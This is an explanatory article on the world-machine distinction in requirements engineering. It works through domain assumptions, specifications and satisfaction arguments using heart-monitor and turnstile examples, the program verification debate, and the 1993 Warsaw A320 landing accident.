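# The world-machine distinction and failures from wrong domain assumptions

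## Requirements, specifications and the world a machine acts on

The world-machine distinction is an idea from requirements engineering, the part of software engineering that deals with what a computer system is for. The world is whatever the system exists to affect, such as patients, lifts, aircraft or bank accounts. The machine is the computer and the software that developers build. People who commission a system want something to be true in the world, but developers can decide only how the machine behaves where it interacts with the world. The expectation that this behaviour will produce the desired result rests on assumptions about how the world works. If one of those assumptions is false, the system can fail even when the software behaves exactly as its developers intended.

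Much of the vocabulary comes from Michael Jackson, a British software consultant and researcher. In *The meaning of requirements*, Jackson (1997) distinguishes these failures from programming errors, such as those in the Therac-25 radiotherapy machine. The computer may run correctly and the program may satisfy its specification, but the outcome can still be disastrous if the developers misunderstood what people needed or reasoned from false beliefs about the environment. The losses of the first Ariane 5 rocket and NASA's Mars Polar Lander are examples of such failures.

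### A monitor for a patient's heart

*A Reference Model for Requirements and Specifications* (Carl Gunter, Elsa Gunter, Michael Jackson and Pamela Zave, 2000) uses a simple example. A hospital wants a nurse to receive a warning if a patient's heart stops. The equipment consists of a sensor that picks up sound from the patient's chest, a buzzer, and a computer between them. The developers program the computer to turn on the buzzer whenever the sound falls below a threshold.

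The hospital gets what it wanted only if two conditions outside the program hold. A stopped heart must make the sound fall below the threshold, and a nurse must always be close enough to hear the buzzer. When the heart stops, a noisy ventilator beside the bed may keep the sound level up, or the only nurse on duty may be at the far end of the building. In either case the patient dies, even though nothing is wrong with the monitor.

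In this example, the *world*, which Jackson and Zave more often call the environment, includes the patient, the ventilator, the nurse and the way the hospital staffs the ward. *Terminology*, a University of Waterloo glossary for students, limits the term to the portion of the real world relevant to the project. The *machine* is the computer with its program, together with the sensor and buzzer that connect it to the ward. The boundary between world and machine depends on the task. Jackson points out that for programmers writing an operating system kernel, the other programs running on the same computer are part of the environment.

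The *interface* between the world and the machine consists of the events and states that belong to both. Jackson usually illustrates this with a lift. When the lift car reaches the second floor, a sensor in the shaft switches on and a bit in the computer's memory changes, and he treats the sensor's state and the bit's as a single shared state. The interface excludes events that occur only in the world, such as a passenger giving up waiting and walking off, and states that exist only in the machine, such as the position of the computer's disk heads. In the monitor, the interface consists only of the sound level at the sensor and the sounding of the buzzer. Whether the heart is beating and whether a nurse is in earshot are *hidden phenomena*, facts about the world that the machine cannot observe directly. These are also the facts the hospital cares about, since customers usually want an effect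 some way down the causal chain from the computer.

A *requirement* is a condition that people want to hold in the world. The monitor's requirement is that a nurse is warned whenever the patient's heart stops. It doesn't mention sensors or buzzers, and it would make equal sense if a person sat by the bed taking the patient's pulse. A *specification* is a condition on the interface alone. The monitor's specification is that the buzzer goes off when the sound falls below the threshold, which a programmer can implement without knowing what a heart is. For Jackson, the practical value of a specification is that programmers can judge their work without studying the ward, and people who know the ward can reason about the machine without reading the code.

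*Domain assumptions* are statements about how the world behaves whatever the machine does, and they connect the specification to the requirement. Engineers call the reasoning from domain assumptions and specification to requirement a satisfaction argument. The monitor's argument needs one assumption about hearts and sound and another about nurses. In *From Worlds to Machines*, a tribute to Jackson, van Lamsweerde (2009) would class the first as a domain hypothesis, a description that people can check but not enforce. He would call the second an "expectation" because it prescribes behaviour to people whom the machine cannot compel, so the hospital may have to write a staffing rule and make sure the staff follow it.

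There are also requirements that no machine could meet through its existing interface. Jackson imagines a customer who wants the lift to cancel a request if the passenger who made it gets out early. No program can do this, because the buttons and floor sensors do not detect which passenger pressed which button or who has left. Somebody has to change the lift first, which Jackson calls environment engineering and treats as a different job from software development.

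### Saying what the words stand for

"Heart", "stopped" and "warned" are ordinary words, but a computer works with formal terms. A *designation* is an informal rule that says which real things a formal term stands for. The developers of the monitor might write HeartStopped(p, t) and designate it as "at time t, the heart of patient p is pumping no blood". A heart in ventricular fibrillation quivers and pumps nothing but still has electrical activity, so a designation based on electrical activity would count a dying patient's heart as still going. "Warned" needs as much care. If it means only that the buzzer sounded, the argument no longer needs the assumption about the nurse, but it also no longer shows that the monitor serves its purpose.

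Jackson concedes that no such rule can be perfect, because the world is informal and hard cases always turn up. He asks for rules that are good enough for the world as it will be during the system's working life. The designation "is a bird" is good enough for a children's zoo but not for the study of evolution. Some familiar words are too ambiguous to designate. An airline system seems to need "flight", but it is unclear whether a cancelled flight counts as one, or a flight split between two planes. Jackson advises designating planes, take-offs and landings, which observers can recognise reliably, and defining whatever else the system needs in terms of those.

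Jackson's example of what can go wrong without clear designations is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A light on the control panel indicated that a valve was shut when it was open. The light showed only whether current was flowing in the electromagnet that worked the valve. Jackson argues that the lack of a clear designation for "valve shut" made the mistake easy. A written designation might not have prevented it, but would at least have distinguished the state of the valve from the current.

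### Which side controls an event

The world and the machine can share an event that only one of them controls. In the monitor, the world controls the sound at the sensor and the machine controls the buzzer. *Deriving Specifications from Requirements* (Jackson and Zave, 1995) illustrates this with a turnstile at the entrance to a zoo. Visitors insert coins and push the barrier, and the computer sends signals that lock and unlock it. All four kinds of event are shared. The computer cannot detect a fifth kind, the visitor's entry into the zoo.

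Jackson and Zave define control as the power to perform an event spontaneously when nothing else rules it out. Visitors control pushes, but the machine can prevent them by locking the barrier, on the assumption that the turnstile's barrier does not move when locked. No signal from the machine can make visitors pay or stop them from paying. So if the zoo wants entries never to exceed payments, the machine has to hold back entries.

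They also hold that each kind of event has only one controller. If a nurse could sound the buzzer by hand to test it, they would treat the nurse's test and the machine's alarm as two kinds of event.

One test of a specification is whether a programmer can make it true. "The sound shall fall below the threshold when the heart stops" is worded like a specification and mentions the interface, but its truth depends on the heart and the acoustics of the chest, which no programmer controls. It is a domain assumption, whatever heading it appears under, and someone has to check whether it holds.

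### What is the case and what people want

Grammarians distinguish the indicative mood, which states a fact, from the optative, which expresses a wish. Domain assumptions are indicative, while requirements and specifications are optative. For example, the hospital wants a nurse to be warned, and the developers commit to making the buzzer sound. All three concern the ward after the monitor is installed, so an assumption that was true beforehand is of no use if installing the monitor makes it false.

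English does not distinguish the indicative and optative moods well. A University of Washington teaching slide, *Optative vs. indicative moods*, discusses Jackson's example about escalators and shoes. "Everyone on the escalator is wearing shoes" can be a report, which gives the designers no reason to think about bare feet, or a rule, which means somebody must decide what happens when a barefoot person steps on.

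In a long document that mostly describes what the new system will do, readers can take the sentence "a nurse is always within earshot of the buzzer" in different ways. The programmers read it as a fact about the hospital that somebody has checked, while the ward manager reads it as something the system will take care of, so nobody checks it or provides for it. Mixing moods hides assumptions in this way, and the mistake matters because wishes and statements of fact need different treatment. As van Lamsweerde observes, people can negotiate a wish, weaken it or find an alternative, but they cannot do this with a fact. Unlike a wish, which may go unfulfilled, an indicative sentence may be false, and observation can show that it is.

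Jackson and Zave therefore keep the moods in separate descriptions and label each description as a whole, so that a sentence's mood depends on which description it is in, not on "shall" or "will". Their first reason is that differences between verbs are too subtle, and many formal notations have no moods. They also point out that a successful system makes its requirements true. Once the monitor works, "a nurse is warned when the heart stops" describes the ward, and if the verbs carried the mood, someone would have to rewrite the document.

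### Verification and validation

Engineers make a related distinction between two kinds of checking, validation and verification. The software engineer Barry Boehm (1984) phrased the question for validation as "am I building the right product?" and the question for verification as "am I building the product right?" *Requirements Engineering for Software and Systems* repeats his wording.

A team could verify the monitor in a laboratory without a patient by playing recorded sounds to the sensor, letting the level drop below the threshold and checking whether the buzzer goes off each time. With enough effort, they might prove mathematically that the program cannot behave any other way. Validation means checking whether the monitor serves the hospital's need, which requires knowledge of failing hearts, ventilators and night shifts. Verification against the specification, however thorough, cannot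 reveal a false domain assumption, because the specification does not contain the assumption.

Edsger Dijkstra, the Dutch computer scientist, made much the same distinction but drew a different conclusion from it. Jackson (2005), in *Problem frames and software engineering*, quotes his description of the specification as a "firewall" between two problems. The "correctness problem" is how to design something that meets the specification, and Dijkstra thought mathematical methods could deal with it. The "pleasantness problem" is whether anyone would want the result, which he left to psychology and experiment, outside computer science. Jackson also relies on the firewall, since he argues for specifications on the grounds that programmers can work from them in isolation, but he rejects the division of labour. If software developers are responsible only for correctness, it is unclear who is responsible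 for meeting the nurse's needs. *Engineering and Software Engineering* makes the same reply to Dijkstra using the example of a radiotherapy system, whose developers have to ask whether patients receive their prescribed doses at the prescribed places.

### Where the distinction came from

Jackson and Zave opposed the view, still common, that requirements state *what* a program does and design states *how*. Both halves are about the program. "Sound the buzzer when the level drops" counts as a *what* under this view, so a team could call it the requirement without ever mentioning a heart. The distinction also depends on the speaker, since one person's *what* is another's *how*. Jackson and Zave ask whether the turnstile project is about a barrier, admitting visitors or the zoo's profits, and whether, if it is about profits, the developers might recommend selling the land. They answer that a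 list of designations fixes where in the world the requirement lies. In a passage from his 1995 book, quoted in Verhoeff's (2003) collection *Software Requirements & Specifications by Michael Jackson*, Jackson keeps the two words but says developers should look for the *what* in the world and the *how* in the machine.

Jackson recalls that early computers were only loosely connected to their surroundings, through punched cards and tape, so it seemed natural for developers to begin at the point where data reached the computer. Many programs also just reproduced an existing clerical system. At the NATO conferences of 1968 and 1969, which popularized the term "software engineering", participants took it to mean the engineering of programs.

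van Lamsweerde traces the correction to Jackson (1978), in *Information Systems*, a conference paper which pointed out that the things and events a developer must consider at the requirements stage belong to the real world around the software. It did not settle the matter. Specification languages multiplied, and it was often unclear whether a given diagram depicted objects in the software or their counterparts outside. Zave, who worked with Jackson at AT&T, remembers that the two of them were puzzled by control and by what it means to refine a requirement, and felt unable to write meaningful specifications until they understood such things better. Jackson (1995), in *The World and the Machine*, a keynote address, argued that software developers neglect the balance between the two concerns of its title, and laid on this neglect some of the blame for the gulf between researchers and practitioners.

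Zave and Jackson's *Four Dark Corners of Requirements Engineering* (1997) gives the strictest version of the idea, arguing that every description in requirements engineering should describe the environment. Zave later said more bluntly that the environment is not the most important thing, "it is the only thing". Specifications meet this standard because they describe the interface, which the world and the machine share, whereas the program's internal workings belong only to the machine. The reference model of 2000, which includes a patient monitor example, condensed the scheme. The University of Waterloo was still teaching the model in 2023, in a course by Godfrey, Berry and Trefler (*A reference model for requirements engineering*, 2023).

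Part of the claim follows from how Jackson defines a requirement. Clients also use the word for demands that a program be written in a particular language or delivered by January. Jackson grants that they have a case, but reserves the word for what the system should bring about. He also excludes problems with no physical setting, such as factorising a large number. A practical difficulty is that the interface is rarely settled when a project begins. Van Lamsweerde considers a car whose handbrake might release at the press of a button, at a spoken command, or automatically, based on signs that the driver wants to move off. Each option involves different shared events and needs different assumptions.

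By 2005 Jackson thought that almost everyone paid lip service to describing the world but few did it. He wrote that an attempt to describe the world soon turns into a description of the database that is supposed to represent it. His earlier example of a warehouse shows how easily this happens. A program can calculate the number of widgets in stock from recorded deliveries and withdrawals, but the result matches the number on the shelves only if nobody steals any.

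## How a specification is shown to meet a requirement

The case for the heart monitor is a short chain of reasoning from a stopped heart to a quiet chest, then to a buzzer, and then to a nurse. Gunter and colleagues' reference model expresses such chains in logic so that people can check them step by step. The model has five parts. The domain assumptions W, the requirement R and the specification S are already familiar. (Jackson and Zave write E for W, and the Waterloo course writes D.) The other two describe the machine. P is the program, and M is the platform it runs on, here a computer with a sensor and a buzzer.

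The model also sorts events and states into four groups, according to which side controls them and whether the other side can observe them.

| Group | Who controls it | Can the other side observe it? | In the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| eₕ | world | no | the heartbeat, the nurse's whereabouts |
| eᵥ | world | yes | the sound at the sensor |
| sᵥ | machine | yes | the buzzer |
| sₕ | machine | no | sensor readings in memory |

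W and R may refer to anything except sₕ, because the computer's memory is hidden from the hospital. P and M may refer to anything except eₕ. S may refer only to eᵥ and sᵥ, the two groups that make up the interface.

### Adequacy

The main thing to show is that S is *adequate*. Whatever happens, if W and S both hold, then R must hold too. In symbols:

∀ eₕ, eᵥ, sᵥ: W ∧ S ⇒ R

Here ∀ means "for all", ∧ means "and" and ⇒ means "implies". For the monitor, let H stand for "the patient's heart has stopped", L for "the sound at the sensor is below the threshold", B for "the buzzer sounds" and N for "a nurse is warned". Leaving timing aside, the three descriptions are:

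- W: H ⇒ L, and B ⇒ N
- S: L ⇒ B
- R: H ⇒ N

If H is true, L follows from the assumption about hearts, B from the specification, and N from the assumption about nurses. If either assumption is missing, N no longer follows from H.

The words "whatever happens" rule out implications that are true only by chance. Suppose no patient's heart stops during the monitor's first year. Then H ⇒ N is true for that year even if the buzzer is unplugged, but this doesn't show that the monitor works. Jackson therefore requires that R be deducible from W and S with no further knowledge of the environment. An implication that merely happened to be true would be another claim about the ward that somebody had to check.

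When the deduction fails, Godfrey and colleagues tell their students to look for one of three faults: the requirement is unreasonable, the machine does too little, or the argument is missing assumptions about the world. Their example of the third is a traffic light that never shows green to two crossing roads at once. To conclude that cars never collide, one must also assume, roughly, that drivers obey the law and their cars work. The students then have to make that assumption unnecessary, and the suggested answers are steel walls that pop up on red and a light that controls the cars by radio. Both still depend on working hardware and a power supply, so engineers can replace some assumptions with others but can't eliminate them all.

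### Arguments that prove too much

In logic, "if A then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. If A contradicts itself, the implication is therefore true whatever B is. Logicians call this vacuous truth, and it makes adequacy alone too weak a test.

The contradiction may lie inside W. Suppose W includes "a nurse is always within earshot of the buzzer" and also, from the night rota, "at 3 a.m. the only nurse is in the pharmacy, out of earshot". No course of events satisfies both, so every specification is adequate, even one for a monitor that never buzzes. Gunter and colleagues therefore require W to be *consistent*, which means that at least one course of events satisfies it (∃ means "there exist"):

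∃ eₕ, eᵥ, sᵥ: W

This is a low bar, since assumptions can be consistent with one another and all be false.

S can also conflict with a consistent W. Suppose the specification is "the sound at the sensor never falls below the threshold". Together with W, it implies that the heart never stops, since a stopped heart would lower the sound below the threshold. The requirement that a nurse is warned whenever the heart stops is then trivially satisfied. The specification is adequate, but no programmer can implement it, because the patient controls the sound.

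It is not enough for W and S to be true together in some course of events, because the hurried author's specification passes that test. Both it and W are true on an afternoon when every heart keeps beating. A stricter test is that for every input W allows, some output satisfies both W and S. The hurried author's specification fails this test because no output can satisfy it once the sound has fallen.

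Even the stricter test is too weak. Gunter and colleagues show this with a specification of the form "S₁ or S₂", where S₁ is good and S₂ is bad. In the ward example, W could include the statement that no buzzer there is ever louder than 90 decibels, because the electricity supply cuts out if a buzzer draws enough current to exceed that level. S₁ is "when the sound is low, buzz at 80 decibels", and S₂ is "when the sound is low, buzz at 110 decibels". S₂ and W together imply that the sound is never low, hence that the heart never stops, hence R. So "S₁ or S₂" is adequate, and it passes the stricter test because the 80-decibel buzz is always available. But a builder who delivers the 110-decibel version has also met the specification, and when a heart stops, that version cuts off the electricity supply and nobody hears a buzzer.

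The condition that Gunter and colleagues settle on is *relative consistency*:

∀ eᵥ: (∃ eₕ, sᵥ: W) ⇒ [(∃ sᵥ: S) ∧ (∀ sᵥ: S ⇒ ∃ eₕ: W)]

In words, for every input that W allows, S must allow at least one output, and every output that S allows must be compatible with W. A specification that allows the 110-decibel buzz fails because W rules out that buzz. The monitor's original specification passes because W allows the buzzer to sound, and to stay silent when the monitored sound is normal.

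None of these tests detects when the hospital's requirement is too weak. A buzzer that never stops satisfies both S and R, at least until the nurses learn to ignore it. By then, the constant buzzing has made false one of the assumptions the machine depends on.

Gunter and colleagues divide the work between buyer and builder. The buyer has to establish adequacy, the consistency of W and the relative consistency of S, all of which require knowledge of the ward. The builder has to show that for every input S provides for, the program on its platform does something, and that whatever it does satisfies S. Together, these results show that M and P guarantee S, and that W and S guarantee R, which is what the hospital wants. The division also helps assign responsibility after an accident. If the sound dropped and the buzzer stayed silent, the builder failed. If the buzzer stayed silent because a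 ventilator kept the sound up, the builder's program satisfied S but the buyer's W was false.

### A missing minus sign

A respected method from David Parnas and colleagues had already allowed vacuous truth. It describes a control system with four variables: a monitored quantity m in the world, the input i that sensors deliver to the software, the output o from the software, and a controlled quantity c in the world. Five relations connect them. NAT covers what nature allows m and c to be, and REQ is the requirement that links m and c. IN describes the sensors, OUT the actuators and SOF the software. The software is acceptable if NAT, IN, SOF and OUT together imply REQ. The requirement must also be feasible, meaning that for every m that nature allows, some c satisfies both NAT and REQ.

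Gunter and colleagues found a counterexample that depends on a sign. By NAT, m is always negative and c is always positive. The requirement is that c should equal −m after a delay of three time units:

- REQ: c(t+3) = −m(t)
- IN: i(t+1) = m(t)
- OUT: c(t+1) = o(t)

The sensor and the actuator each take one unit of delay, which leaves one for the software. Correct software would reverse the sign of its input, so that o(t+1) = −i(t). Suppose the programmer forgets the minus sign, so that the software copies its input and o(t+1) = i(t).

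If m is −5 at time 0, then i is −5 at time 1, o is −5 at time 2 and c is −5 at time 3. But NAT requires that c never be negative. The four relations on the left of the implication therefore contradict one another, so they imply every statement, including REQ, and the wrong software counts as acceptable. The feasibility condition doesn't rule this software out, because it doesn't involve the software. It holds when m is −5 because a c of 5 satisfies both NAT and REQ.

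Anyone who switched the device on would see that something was wrong, but people who rely on the proof could miss the mistake, because a theorem prover would correctly report that the implication holds. Checking relative consistency exposes the mistake, because the sensors deliver negative inputs, the software turns them into negative outputs, and W (here NAT, IN and OUT) is incompatible with a negative output.

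### Deriving a specification

Nothing so far explains where S comes from. Jackson and Zave derive one for their zoo turnstile, where entries must never exceed payments. Entries and payments need not alternate, because a teacher may put in coins for a whole class. If Enter# and Coin# are the numbers of entries and coins so far, the requirement is:

Enter# ≤ Coin#

A requirement must follow three rules to serve as a specification. It may mention only shared phenomena, it may constrain only what the machine controls, and what it demands at any moment may depend only on what has already happened. This requirement breaks all three, because entries are hidden from the machine, visitors control the coins, and the inequality must still hold after events that haven't happened yet. The third rule also excludes machines that respond to coins nobody has inserted yet, which the reference model's formulas,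 taken literally, would allow.

The first step is to get rid of Enter. The turnstile's construction supplies a domain assumption: pushes and entries alternate, beginning with a push. At any moment, then, the number of entries is either equal to the number of pushes or one less:

Push# − 1 ≤ Enter# ≤ Push#

So if the machine keeps Push# ≤ Coin#, the requirement Enter# ≤ Coin# also holds. The new condition involves only events the machine can detect. It is slightly stronger than the requirement, because it forbids an unpaid push before the visitor has even entered. Jackson and Zave argue that this is unavoidable, because after the push the barrier keeps turning by itself and moves the visitor into the zoo, and the machine can neither stop it nor make anyone insert another coin.

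Visitors still control the pushes, so the next step replaces pushes with locking signals. This assumes that nobody can push a locked barrier, which holds as long as the signals alternate, beginning with "unlock". Nobody knows how the turnstile responds to two "lock" signals in a row; it might ignore the second or jam. Rather than guess, Jackson and Zave specify that the machine must alternate the signals.

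The rest follows from comparing the number of pushes with the number of coins. When the two are equal, the machine must not unlock a locked barrier, and it must lock an unlocked one before anyone can push again. Hydraulic damping in the turnstile guarantees at least 750 milliseconds between a push and the entry that follows, and at least another 10 before the next push, so the machine has 760 milliseconds to lock the barrier. Jackson and Zave prefer a machine that waits for part of that time before locking, because another coin may arrive and make locking unnecessary.

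The zoo's other requirement is that people who have paid can get in. No machine could strictly satisfy this, since a police cordon might stop them or they might change their minds. Jackson and Zave therefore weaken it to require only that the machine not prevent them from entering. The machine must not lock the barrier while a coin has been paid but not yet used for entry, and if the barrier is locked when someone pays, the machine must unlock it within 250 milliseconds.

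Three domain assumptions and five clauses of specification together entail the two requirements, though Jackson and Zave concede that their steps are too informal to count as a proof. The derivation still shows what each assumption is for, and so what would go wrong if it were false. If the damping wears out and visitors can push again after half a second, a machine that waits longer than that before locking will record more pushes than coins, which anyone reading its log can see. If two visitors squeeze through on a single push, nobody could detect the problem from the log.

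### Two worlds that look the same

The squeezing visitors are an example of a general result. If two possible worlds look the same at the interface but R is true in only one of them, no check at the interface can by itself determine whether R is true.

Let w be a complete course of events, including hidden ones, and let I(w) be the part of it that takes place at the interface. An interface-level check C is a procedure whose verdict depends only on I(w). Suppose two worlds w₁ and w₂ have I(w₁) = I(w₂), but R is true in w₁ and false in w₂. C has the same input in both worlds, so it gives the same verdict. The verdict "R holds" would be wrong about w₂, and "R fails" would be wrong about w₁.

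For the monitor, w₁ is a night on which the patient's heart beats normally and the buzzer stays silent. In w₂ the heart has stopped, but a ventilator produces the same sound at the sensor, so the buzzer stays silent. The monitor satisfies S on both nights. In a second pair of worlds, the heart stops and the buzzer sounds, and the only difference is that in one of them the nurse is at the far end of the building.

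More work on the same data doesn't help, and neither does a longer log if the longer logs also match. A randomized check has the same chance of each verdict in both worlds, so if it is right 90 per cent of the time in w₁, it is right at most 10 per cent of the time in w₂. If the tester can also intervene, for instance by sounding the buzzer to see what happens, "look the same" has to mean that both worlds would respond identically to anything the tester does through the interface. The proof still holds under that definition. The result doesn't depend on how the machine works inside, so it covers both a hand-written controller and a neural network.

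By the same reasoning, a machine cannot behave differently in two situations that produce the same signals. Jackson's lift customer was asking for this when they wanted the lift to cancel the request of a passenger who gets out early. Jackson and Zave imagine a perverse turnstile that sends the same signal for a push and for a coin. The machine would detect every event but could not distinguish a payment from a push.

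The result applies only if R can be true in one world and false in another with the same record at the interface. A requirement can mention hidden phenomena without meeting this condition. For example, "The heart has stopped or it hasn't" mentions the heart but is true in every world. If R never differs between worlds with the same record, then the record determines whether R holds, and a check could in principle use it to find out.

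Engineers can also change the interface. If the monitor receives the full waveform and not just a sound level, a better program may be able to tell a ventilator from a heart. Electrodes on the chest would distinguish many more cases, but if the traces match, they would not distinguish a beating heart from one that still has electrical activity and pumps no blood. Each new sensor removes some pairs of situations that the monitor cannot tell apart, and engineers then have to ask which pairs remain.

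Assumptions also remove pairs, because once the hospital grants W, only worlds in which W holds count. The night with the noisy ventilator is excluded, since a stopped heart did not lower the sound that night. W is adequate if, in every remaining world, R holds if S holds at the interface. With an adequate W, engineers who have tested or proved at the interface that the monitor satisfies S can conclude that a nurse will be warned if a heart stops. R can also hold when S fails. For example, if the sensor falls off a healthy patient and the buzzer stays silent, S has failed, but R still holds because no heart has stopped.

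Like R, W can't be established from interface records alone. It holds on the normal night and fails on the night with the ventilator, but the two nights look the same at the interface. Interface records can sometimes refute an assumption, as with the worn damper, but somebody has to go to the ward and look to establish one about hidden phenomena.

### What no proof covers

On 5 October 1960 the American early-warning radar station at Thule in Greenland reported a large number of Soviet missiles on their way to the United States. The moon had risen and was reflecting the radar signals. In the reference model, the requirement was an alarm only for real missiles, and the false assumption was that only missiles return such echoes. With that assumption in W, a proof that the system met its requirement could have been flawless. The people who assessed the threat avoided disaster by using facts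 that no radar could supply: the system was new, international tension was fairly low, and Khrushchev was in New York.

Brian Cantwell Smith tells this story in *The Limits of Correctness* (1985), a paper he wrote for a symposium on unintentional nuclear war, to explain what proofs about programs leave out. He argues that every program works from a model of its surroundings, which has to ignore most of what is there, but acts on the real surroundings. Logic provides a theory of how programs and descriptions relate to the model, but according to Smith nobody has a theory of how the model relates to the world. Simulations don't fill the gap, since they are built from the same kind of model.

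Smith also objects to the phrase "proof of correctness", because such a proof shows only that a program agrees with a specification, and people write both. In his example, a factoring program is specified to take a number C and produce A and B such that A × B = C. Given 14, it returns 1 and 14. Its author adds that neither answer may be 1, and a new version returns −1 and −14. Both versions provably meet their specifications without doing what the author wanted. Smith would say that such a proof shows "relative consistency". He means agreement between program and specification, whereas in the reference model the phrase concerns a specification and the domain assumptions.

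The reference model partly answers Smith's complaint, because it includes the world in the argument as W. But W is itself a set of sentences. A proof connects the formal term HeartStopped with other formal terms, while people connect it with a patient through a designation, which they apply by looking at the patient. Jackson accepts that a claim that a system satisfies its requirements therefore can't be more accurate than the designations it relies on.

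Fetzer (1988), in *Program verification*, drew the harsher conclusion that a completely reliable general method of guaranteeing a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility". James Fetzer, a philosopher at the University of Minnesota, argued that the field relied on an ambiguity between algorithms and running programs. People can prove things about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but a running program is a physical cause, so what it will do has to be learned from experience.

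Ardis, Basili, Gerhart and seven colleagues replied in an angry letter, *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They called Fetzer's account a "straw man", arguing that nobody in the field claimed to offer absolute guarantees about hardware. Some earlier work supports them. In *Program Verification*, Boyer and Moore give the subject a modest aim, defining it as the use of mathematical techniques to "debug" software and specifications. Fetzer answered that his target was the computer scientist Tony Hoare, who had written that all the consequences of executing a program can in principle be deduced from its text.

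*Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness* (Barwise, 1989) repeated the quotation without Hoare's phrase "in any given environment", and the mathematician Richard Dudley wrote in to complain about the omission. Jon Barwise, a logician, replied that restoring the phrase would not remove the ambiguity. If "environment" means the physical surroundings, Fetzer is right and the deduction is impossible. If it means a mathematical description of them, Hoare is right, but the deduction is only as useful as the description is accurate.

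Peter Ladkin later gave a shorter rebuttal in *Fetzer* (Ladkin, 2019), a message to a mailing list on system safety. He argues that verifying a program means comparing it with a specification, and that if the specification is logically equivalent to "true", the proof takes a single step. This refutes the bare claim that verification is impossible, but it relies on a specification that requires nothing, which a hospital would reject as inadequate. It also doesn't address Fetzer's point about guaranteeing performance.

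The most useful reply is John McCarthy's draft *The Very Idea of Program Verification* (1989), which distinguishes two kinds of specification for programs that interact with the world. Their names come from the philosophy of language, where ordering someone to do something is an "illocutionary" act and getting them to do it is a "perlocutionary" one. For a program that directs landings at an airport, the illocutionary specification relates its inputs to its outputs, and whether the program meets it is a purely mathematical question. The perlocutionary specification is that the aircraft land safely, which also depends on accurate sensors, working radios, obedient pilots, sound aircraft and the absence of planes that aren't using the system. McCarthy says that, given a mathematical theory of these conditions, people can prove that the program meets the perlocutionary specification too, and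 the proof has the same standing as any other result in applied mathematics. In the reference model, this theory is W, the illocutionary specification is S and the perlocutionary specification is R.

Fetzer disagreed with this less than the tone of the debate suggests. In a later newsgroup post, he said he had always accepted that program verification could exist as a branch of applied mathematics. The remaining dispute was over how far to trust the fit between the mathematics and the machine, and the defenders of verification have a good case where the computer itself is concerned. Barwise reports that Bevier and two colleagues argued that a physical logic gate behaves so nearly like its mathematical counterpart that the difference hardly matters. He agrees that models of computers are better than most models in applied mathematics.

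He is much less confident about the world around the computer. A full proof that a system does its job would need a reliable model of its surroundings and its users, including what they believe about the program and whether they can handle a mouse. He writes that modelling the solar system is "a piece of cake" by comparison. Nancy Leveson, a software safety researcher who had signed the letter against Fetzer, came to a similar view. In a later column, which egdaylight quotes in a blog post, she wrote that formal verification "can show only the consistency of two formal models", and that virtually all accidents involving software stem from unsafe requirements.

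## Sensor readings taken for facts in two landing accidents

A machine's designers have to choose a sensor reading to stand for each state that matters, as a low sound level stands for a stopped heart in the hospital monitor. Each choice is a domain assumption, and it is wrong if either the state or the reading can occur without the other. In 1993 an airliner ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw after its systems took nine seconds to register that it had landed. In 1999 NASA lost its Mars Polar Lander, probably because the software recorded a touchdown while the craft was still hanging from its parachute.

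### From wheel pulses to a moving aircraft

After touchdown, pilots slow an airliner partly with reverse thrust, which directs the engines' thrust forwards. Engaging it in flight is especially dangerous, so designers want the control software to make it unavailable in the air. The software can't observe directly whether the aircraft is moving along a runway, but it can detect pulses from sensors on the wheels as they turn. Easterbrook (2004), in *What are requirements?*, a draft textbook chapter, sets out an argument based on these pulses, which he credits to Jackson. Let E stand for "reverse thrust is available", P for "the wheel pulses are on", T for "the wheels are turning" and M for "the aircraft is moving on the runway". With ⇔ for "if and only if", the argument is:

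- S: E ⇔ P
- W: P ⇔ T, and T ⇔ M
- R: E only when M

S and W together imply E ⇔ M, which is stronger than R. Easterbrook states R as a ban on reverse thrust except on the runway, so an aircraft whose reversers never worked would satisfy it. Pilots also need the converse, that reverse thrust is available whenever the aircraft is rolling. This follows too, because every step in the argument is an equivalence.

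Each equivalence contains two implications, and someone has to check both. The software may allow reverse thrust in flight if something turns the wheels, such as the mice Easterbrook imagines stowing away in the wheel compartment and using the wheels for exercise. If the wheels can fail to turn on the runway, the pilots may have no reverse thrust when they need it. Testing the software against S would reveal neither problem, since S refers only to the pulses.

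Easterbrook cites the Warsaw accident as proof that T ⇔ M is not always true. The Airbus A320 that crashed there used a more elaborate test than wheel pulses, and its reversers didn't depend on wheel speed, but its designers also had to decide which readings should count as being on the ground.

### Nine seconds at Warsaw

On 14 September 1993, Lufthansa flight 2904 from Frankfurt landed at Warsaw in heavy rain as a weather front crossed the airport. Other pilots had reported windshear, an abrupt change in the wind, so the crew approached faster than usual. The official *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation Warsaw, 1994) lists the conditions each braking system needed before it would work.

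| System | Condition |
|---|---|
| Ground spoilers (panels that rise from the wings to reduce lift) | both main struts compressed, or the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 72 knots |
| Thrust reversers | both main struts compressed |
| Wheel brakes, in their normal mode | the wheels on both main legs turning faster than 80 per cent of a reference speed calculated by the brake computer |

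The struts are the shock absorbers in the landing gear legs, and each needs a load of at least 6,300 kg to compress. The reverser logic therefore treated the aircraft as on the ground only when both main legs carried at least that load.

The crew expected a crosswind and banked the aircraft slightly to the right to counter it. The right leg came down first, 770 m along a 2,800 m runway. The nose wheel followed three seconds later, and within about two more seconds the crew had set the reverser levers to full, but the reversers did not respond. The left strut did not register a landing until nine seconds after the right one, when the aircraft was 1,525 m along the runway. The spoilers then rose within two seconds and the reversers reached full power within five, but too little runway remained. The aircraft ran off the end at 72 knots and hit an embankment 90 m beyond. One of the two pilots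 and a passenger died.

It is uncertain when the left wheels first touched the runway. The Main Commission refers to "recorded" contact, and its evidence was the switch on the strut, which responds to load, not touch. The record would have been the same whether a wheel was skimming the surface or just above it.

Clive Leyman, an aeronautical engineer, worked out why the struts took so long to compress. His model, in *Engineering Analysis of the Landing Sequence* (Leyman 1996), relies on some aerodynamic values that he had to estimate, but it gives the distance at which the aircraft slowed to 70 knots to within 2 m. The aircraft weighed about 58.8 tonnes. At 152 knots, roughly its speed when the right leg came down, the wings still carried 51.5 tonnes, leaving 7.3 tonnes on the wheels. That was enough to compress one strut, but compressing both would have needed 12.6 tonnes. Leyman estimates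 that even a perfectly level landing would have delayed the braking by about four seconds, until the aircraft slowed to 143 knots.

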